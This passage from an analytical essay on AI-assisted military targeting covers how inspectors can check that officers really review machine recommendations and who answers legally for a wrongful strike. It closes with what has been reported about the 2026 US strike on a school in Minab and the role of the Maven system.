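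Headquarters staff can supply some of the missing information by importing maps, lists of hospitals and schools, and recent commercial images every day, with the date displayed on each. But a list of shelters can become outdated within hours, and an officer may trust it more than its age justifies.

Another solution is for a researcher at an unclassified computer to search public sources on request. The request moves down from a Secret network, so someone must check that it does not reveal the target. Asking about a single farmhouse would reveal the force's interest in it, but asking for everything new in the surrounding district reveals less. The answer can come back by the normal transfer route. This process is too slow when the target is a moving vehicle but quick enough for an attack ten hours away.

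While its long-distance lines are down, the headquarters loses most of this help. Because the officers then know less, they should apply a stricter rule, which will lead them to approve fewer attacks. For instance, they might approve a target only if a drone team or an observer on the ground has confirmed it since the lines failed.

### How an inspector can recognise a real decision

An inspector can begin with the duty roster. If six officers worked eight hours each and decided on 1,000 recommendations, they spent at most 2.9 minutes on each one on average. If the written procedure requires ten minutes, the officers cannot have followed it every time. This calculation requires no access to secret images.

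The best single measure is the share of planted errors that officers catch, as in their trial, but now measured during ordinary shifts. Airports test X-ray screeners similarly, by adding pictures of weapons to scans of real bags. At the headquarters, testers could add three false launchers a day to the ten-minute reviews, or 90 a month. If the officers catch 81, their catch rate is 90 per cent and the true rate probably lies between 82 and 95 per cent. Results for individuals are much less certain. After two or three weeks, one officer may have seen only 20 planted errors, and catching 16 of them is consistent with a true rate of about 56 to 94 per cent.

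Planted errors are dangerous because an officer who misses one has approved an attack on something harmless. A separate program must hold the list of planted items and block them before they reach anyone who plans attacks, and staff should test the block regularly. The planted errors must also resemble the system's real ones. If testers always use the same pictures, officers will learn to recognise the test and may catch every planted error while missing real ones.

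Counting the officers' rejections is an easier check. If sampling shows that 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and the officers reject 40, they caught at most 40 per cent of the errors. They may have caught fewer, since some of the 40 may have been real launchers.

The logs provide further signs:

| What the inspector examines | Consistent with a real decision | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Time per review | Longer for unclear images | Nearly the same for every image |
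| Sources opened | The original image and something independent | Only the recommendation |
| Changes of mind | More frequent when the machine was right | Equally frequent when it was wrong |
| Written reasons | Details of this target | The same sentence repeated |
| Refusals | Some, with no effect on careers | None, or the officers soon move elsewhere |

Each of these signs can mislead on its own. A skilled officer may recognise a launcher quickly, and a unit with no refusals may have received only sound proposals that week. Officers who know which figures the inspector checks can also act to improve them, for example by opening files they do not read. So the inspector should also give 50 approved targets to officers from another headquarters, without telling them the original decision, and investigate every disagreement.

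CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* recommends that units record users' mistakes as well as the software's, and appoint an officer to report them to a higher authority, much as the services already do with accidents. Users who expect punishment for every error they miss will reject anything doubtful or stop reporting mistakes. Individual scores should therefore lead first to training, rest or a different job.

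Finally, the inspector can pick a few of the previous day's approvals, hide the machine's score, and ask the officers to explain their decisions. An officer who made a real decision should be able to say what identified the vehicle, who might have been nearby, and what would have led them to refuse.

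## Establishing who answers for a strike

Suppose an inspector finds that the officers at the invented headquarters do examine their targets, but that one "launcher" they approved was a farm lorry with a family inside. Someone must then establish who answers for the deaths. Military leaders often promise that accountability stays absolute however much AI a force uses, but that promise can mean several things, some truer than others.

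### What "absolute" can mean

One meaning is that accountability never passes to the machine. This is sound, because criminal law does not treat software as someone who can commit a crime, and deleting a model punishes nobody. But it does not identify who answers for a strike.

Each person's accountability does not shrink as more people take part. A strike may involve a developer, a tester, an analyst, a lawyer, the approving officer and a commander. The blame is not split six ways, just as two people who rob a bank together are each guilty of the whole robbery. But several people's small mistakes do not make any one of them guilty of a serious crime. If the tester skipped the winter images, the analyst misdated a photograph and the officer trusted the date, each answers for a modest failing.

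People also use the phrase to mean that ignorance of the system is no excuse. Armed forces can hold commanders to that standard, but in criminal law an honest mistake about the facts is often a defence. A fair rule would not require a commander to know how a model calculates its scores, but would fault one who uses it in snow without asking whether anyone tested it in snow. The headquarters could have its commander sign a one-page list of approved conditions and known faults before each new version enters service, as a record of what the commander knew.

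### Military custom and criminal law

The word "absolute" comes from military custom. Article 0802 of US Navy Regulations makes a commanding officer's responsibility for the command "absolute", except when, and to the extent that, a competent authority relieves the officer or the regulations provide otherwise. The officer may delegate the execution of details but remains responsible for the safety and efficiency of the whole command.

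This rule concerns holding a command and does not define a crime. In June 2017 the American destroyer Fitzgerald collided with a container ship off Japan, and seven sailors died. The captain had been asleep in his cabin. The Navy removed him from command within about two months. It also brought criminal charges, including negligent homicide, but had dropped them all by April 2019, and the Navy secretary censured him by letter instead.

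Criminal law asks what a particular person did and knew. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), a military commander is liable for subordinates' crimes only if prosecutors prove that:

- forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime
- the commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing it or about to
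- the commander did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it, punish it or report it
- the crime resulted from the commander's failure to control the forces properly

The test for civilian superiors, such as most defence ministers, is harder to meet because it requires that they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

Additional Protocol I is narrower than the Rome Statute about what a superior should have known. Under Article 86, superiors are liable if they knew that a subordinate was committing or going to commit a breach, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude this, and did not take all feasible measures against it. Article 87 requires states to make commanders prevent, suppress and report breaches. A commander who never received the model's fault reports has a better defence under the protocol's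 wording than under the Rome Statute, under which commanders arguably should ask for them. That difference could decide a case involving an isolated network, where such reports may go no further than the incident desk.

Command responsibility also applies poorly to software, because a drone is not a subordinate. A commander who keeps launching a drone after it has hit three buses would instead answer directly, as the person who ordered the attacks. Prosecutors would have to prove the commander's state of mind. The Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge. In the case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians, but not negligence. Courts applying these different standards could therefore reach different verdicts on the same commander.

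| Form of accountability | Who answers | What someone has to show | Usual consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military custom | The commanding officer | That it happened under their command | Loss of command, or censure |
| Criminal law, own acts | Whoever ordered or carried out the attack | Intent, or before some courts recklessness | Prison |
| Command responsibility | A superior | A subordinate's crime that the superior knew or should have known of and did not act on | Prison |
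| State responsibility | The state | That its forces broke an international rule | Reparation, such as compensation |

### The responsibility of states

A state answers for the conduct of its armed forces, even when soldiers exceed their orders. The 1907 Hague Convention on land war, to which the United States is a party, already required a warring state to pay compensation for violations by members of its forces. Nobody has to find the guilty individual first, so state responsibility is much better suited than criminal law to an error made up of many small ones.

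State responsibility still has gaps. The law of war does not prohibit every civilian death. If the attackers did everything feasible to check a target and reasonably took it for a military one, the state may have broken no rule. Families of foreign victims can seldom sue a state in its own courts for acts of war, and the International Court of Justice can hear a case between two states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction.

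States sometimes pay without resolving who is legally liable. After the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice. The two settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without accepting legal liability.

### The argument that nobody is fairly responsible

Some philosophers doubt that these forms of accountability can work for weapons that make their own choices. Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that people are responsible for a machine only if they can predict and influence what it does. A machine that keeps learning while in use follows rules that neither its maker nor its operator wrote. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility will not cover them.

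Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar argument to war. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A war is just only if someone can fairly answer for the wrongful deaths in it.
2. The programmer cannot fairly answer if the buyers knew the weapon's limits and its later choices went beyond anything the programmer could foresee.
3. The commander cannot fairly answer for choices that he or she could neither predict nor control.
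4. The machine cannot answer, because nothing anyone did to it would count as punishment.
5. Therefore nobody can fairly answer, and using such a weapon is unjust.

The most common reply is that the commander answers for choosing to deploy the weapon. A commander who cannot predict a particular error may still be able to predict roughly how many there will be. If a weapon hits the wrong vehicle once in 1,000 attacks, a commander who authorises 2,000 attacks should expect about two such errors, and can fairly be held responsible for accepting them. This weakens the premise about commanders, provided tests have measured the error rate under similar conditions. If nobody has measured it, the commander answers for deploying the weapon without knowing the risk. The reply is less convincing if the commander took every reasonable care and the weapon failed in a way no test could have revealed.

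Marcus Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility*, replies that developers and the chain of command can share responsibility. Sparrow considers the candidates one at a time and clears each of full responsibility, but each may still bear some. For example, a developer is responsible for hiding a fault, and a general for setting an impossible pace. In practice, though, each person can blame someone else, and an outsider needs good records to tell who is right.

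In *War Torts* (2016), Rebecca Crootof largely accepts that nobody may be criminally liable when an autonomous weapon commits a serious violation that no person intended or recklessly allowed, but she proposes that the state should pay anyway. Countries already have similar rules for some dangerous activities. A company that uses explosives, for example, may have to pay for damage even if it was careful, because it chose to take the risk and can best afford the cost. Compensation without fault would help families sooner and give governments a reason to buy safer weapons. But it does not meet Sparrow's demand that someone bear moral responsibility, and a rich state might treat the payments as a running cost. States would also have to agree to the scheme, and those most likely to use such weapons have the least reason to agree.

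One can also reject Sparrow's opening premise. A shell with a defective fuse may kill a farmer even though the factory, the inspectors and the gunners all did their jobs properly. Few people would call the whole war unjust because of such a terrible accident. Sparrow can answer that the shell did not choose the farmer. His argument is therefore strongest against a weapon with a great deal of freedom to select its targets, and it barely applies to the headquarters, where an officer decides on every target. If nobody answers for a strike there, it is more likely because nobody kept the evidence.

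### Blame that falls on the nearest operator

A force can also blame the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In her account, the operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, while the system and its makers escape it.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the control panel light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators misunderstood what was happening, and much of the blame fell on them. Another is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the surprised pilots had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely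 practised.

An officer who approves targets is in the same position. The officer's name is on the approval, while the person who halved the review time or left an old map in the database is not named anywhere. On an isolated network, the developer cannot see what happened, so the officer also has few outsiders who could speak in their defence. Some officers are careless, and Elish's warning does not excuse them. A good record should expose their carelessness as readily as it clears an officer who had 20 seconds and a misleading picture.

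### The record of each strike

The routine logs that staff use for monitoring are not enough to reconstruct a strike. For each one, the headquarters should keep a separate file:

| What to keep | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Hash of the weights, software version and settings | Was this the version that someone approved? |
| Original images and reports with their dates, and a list of the databases searched | Was the error already in the information? |
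| The recommendation, its score and any warnings | Did the system make the error? |
| A recording of the officer's screen, with times | What could the officer have noticed, and in how long? |
| The decision, its written reason and the decider's name, with any earlier refusal | Who decided, and on what grounds? |
| The last check before the attack, the weapon used and the later damage assessment | Did anything change after approval? |

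Staff should record the screen because display software changes, and nobody can be sure a year later whether a warning appeared in red or was hidden in a closed menu. They also have to keep every version of the model's weights so that investigators can run the same image through the same model. The list of databases searched matters because investigators can also use it to find which ones nobody searched.

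The files need little storage. If each one holds 500 megabytes and the headquarters makes 12 strikes a day, they fill 6 gigabytes a day, or about 2.2 terabytes a year. Clock drift is a less obvious difficulty. An isolated computer cannot set its clock from the internet, and one that gains a second a day will be about three minutes fast after six months. A refusal could then appear to come after the attack it was meant to stop, so all the machines in the enclave need to share one local time source.

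Each file can include the hash of the previous one, so that deleting or changing a file breaks the chain and makes the tampering visible. Once a day, the headquarters can also send the latest hash, a string of 64 characters, to a court or inspector outside the enclave. The hash does not reveal what the files contain, but the recipient can use it years later to check that the files are unchanged. The files should be kept that long because the Rome Statute sets no time limit for prosecuting war crimes.

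A drone that explodes on its target destroys its own record. Before launch, staff can store the software version, the limits the commander set and the information they were based on. If the link is down, the drone's last images are lost, so investigators can judge the commander's decision but may never learn why the drone chose that target. No record shows what an officer was thinking, and officers who expect lawyers to read their reasons may write them with lawyers in mind.

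### Who may read a secret record

If only the unit can read the file, the people who may be at fault control the evidence. At a minimum, the force should give access to an inspector outside the chain of command, cleared members of the legislature's defence committees, and the judge and both sides' lawyers in any trial. In American courts-martial, a judge can allow a summary of secret evidence in place of the original. An accused officer needs access as much as a prosecutor does, since the file may show that someone or something else was at fault.

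How useful these readers are depends on their powers and staff. To protect national security, the US defence secretary can stop an inquiry by the Pentagon's inspector general, who must then report this to Congress. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports, based on accounts from more than a dozen current and former national security staff, that the Trump administration has fired inspectors general and lowered the level at which officials can authorise lethal force. The GAO found that the Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

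Congress has had difficulty too. *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the senior minority members of two House committees asked for a closed briefing on matters including how the government keeps its AI-related documents. *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (72news.ru, 2026), which relays reporting by The Atlantic, describes a memo of 3 March that ended support for congressional visits to the Iran war's command area unless Hegseth personally approved them. The Pentagon reportedly turned down both a Democratic and a Republican senator.

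Families and the public will see only what officials release. Some secrecy is justified, because a full file would reveal the model's weaknesses. But a force can usually disclose what it hit, how many people died, which check failed and what it has changed since, without revealing how its sensors work. For example, disclosing that a database still listed a school as a barracks would not help an enemy hide a launcher.

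### What is known about the strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The fullest account, Bloomberg's *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), published in the Los Angeles Times, reports more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. Iranian officials put the total at about 175, and there is no final count.

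The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. An Associated Press investigation found that at least one US missile hit the school, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, and Bloomberg describes two Tomahawks. In March, Turse's *Pentagon Report* (2026) attributed the deaths to a US "targeting error". CBS News' *CENTCOM chief tells senators Iran's hold on Strait of Hormuz has weakened* (2026) reports that a preliminary American assessment in March also pointed to the United States.

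Admiral Brad Cooper heads US Central Command, which carried out the attack. In May he declined to accept responsibility before a House committee, but said that his staff had reviewed 39 reported strikes on schools and that only Minab correlated with a US strike, according to Anadolu's *US lawmakers press CENTCOM chief on deadly Iran school strike*. President Trump told Fox News in July that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened.

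The Pentagon's inquiry, which began in March, has published no findings. As late as 22 November, 72news.ru reported that the causes remained undisclosed. What outsiders know of the inquiry comes mainly from unnamed officials with direct involvement in it, who told Bloomberg about a series of smaller failures:

- US intelligence still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances had divided the school from the base by 2017, and that by 2018 it had a football pitch and painted walls.
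- An analyst noticed changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system with no connection to the main targeting database.
- The administration wanted an overwhelming first assault, which shortened the time for finalising targets. American forces hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours.
- No specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed the site. Hegseth had cut Central Command's team from ten people to one, and planners did not involve the group. The review was routine but not mandatory, and it might not have caught the error.
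- Some staff relied too heavily on the AI in Palantir's Maven Smart System.

These officials were well placed to know, but they chose what to disclose, and nobody outside can compare their account with the documents.

On 17 September, a UN fact-finding mission went further, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. According to Gulf News, the experts concluded that the missiles were aimed at the school building and had not missed a target at the nearby base. The White House called the Human Rights Council's work "unserious nonsense", and the State Department rejected the findings.

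The mission's version differs from Bloomberg's in one respect. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that, according to the mission, the Americans relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, while the officials Bloomberg cited described a wrongly classified building on a long target list. Both may be true, and a strike record would show which information the approving officers had.

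### Whether AI played a part

Maven was part of the process that led to the strike. The school, under its old classification, went into the system with other possible targets and came out among those recommended for the first day. The officials Bloomberg cited said that Maven had cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes.

There is no public evidence that AI decided on the attack. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) makes the same point and cites Cooper's statement that humans kept the final authority over what to hit and when. Nothing published suggests that image-recognition software mistook the school for a base. The wrong label was years old and already in the intelligence records. It is also unclear how far Maven's ranking, rather than the staff's choices, moved the site up the list.

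The remaining charge is over-reliance. Some personnel expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and one person familiar with the work says it has caught some anomalies. This suggests that software could probably have helped, but it does not show that Palantir had promised such a check before the strike.

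If the officials are right, no one was clearly assigned to check that the target information was current. Palantir employees with security clearances work at Central Command's headquarters to keep the software running, so having the developer on site does not solve this problem. A force has to name the person who confirms that each target's information is current, and put that name in the strike record.

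Outdated databases caused similar disasters before this generation of AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. Planners had located the wrong building, and the databases that should have caught the mistake still listed the embassy at its former address. The CIA later dismissed one officer and reprimanded others. Without Maven, staff preparing the Iran strikes would have started from the same false entry. They might have had more time to notice it, or faced the same deadline with slower tools. On the present evidence, AI probably contributed by speeding up the work and giving people false confidence in it, but nobody can say whether the school would have survived without AI.

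### Who answers for Minab

Cooper, whose command made the attack, is by military custom the first person expected to answer for it. He told Congress he had ordered an investigation led by an outside organisation, which is better than having the command investigate itself.

Criminal liability is much harder to establish. If everyone who handled the target honestly believed it was a base, a court that requires intent would find no crime, and without a subordinate's crime there is no command responsibility. The UN mission, however, found that the United States had acted "recklessly" and had been aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. Recklessness could be enough under the Yugoslav tribunal's approach but perhaps not under the Rome Statute. The finding concerns the country as a whole, and the mission's standard of "reasonable grounds" is lower than the standard for a criminal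 conviction. A prosecutor would still have to show what a particular officer knew, for instance whether anyone who approved the strike had seen the 2019 note.

The ICC is unlikely to hear such a case. The United States and Iran signed the Rome Statute but never ratified it, so the court would normally need either Iran to accept its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto, to refer the case.

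The case against the United States as a state is stronger. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, and commercial images showed a playground. If the published accounts are accurate, it is hard to argue that checking was not feasible. The urgency of a first strike might excuse some shortcuts, but the school had been visible for years before the planning began.

Members of Congress have been demanding the inquiry's findings since at least July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The military also delayed a related review of the intelligence, according to a CNN report relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In October, Hegseth's advisers told some staff that the report would not appear until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according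 to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Bloomberg's sources said the report had been all but complete for months, while the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, but the Pentagon would still decide when it is complete.

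Even then, the report may not assign blame. The Army's inquiry into an Iranian drone strike that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait on 1 March produced nearly 400 heavily redacted pages. The Army has briefed families on it but has not published it, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. The inquiry recommended no discipline. An official said it was meant to establish the facts and that identifying misconduct would have required a different type of inquiry, as IBTimes UK's *Army Inquiry Recommends No Disciplinary Action Over US Soldiers' Deaths in Kuwait* reports. If the Minab investigators had a similar task, deciding who was at fault would still require a second inquiry.
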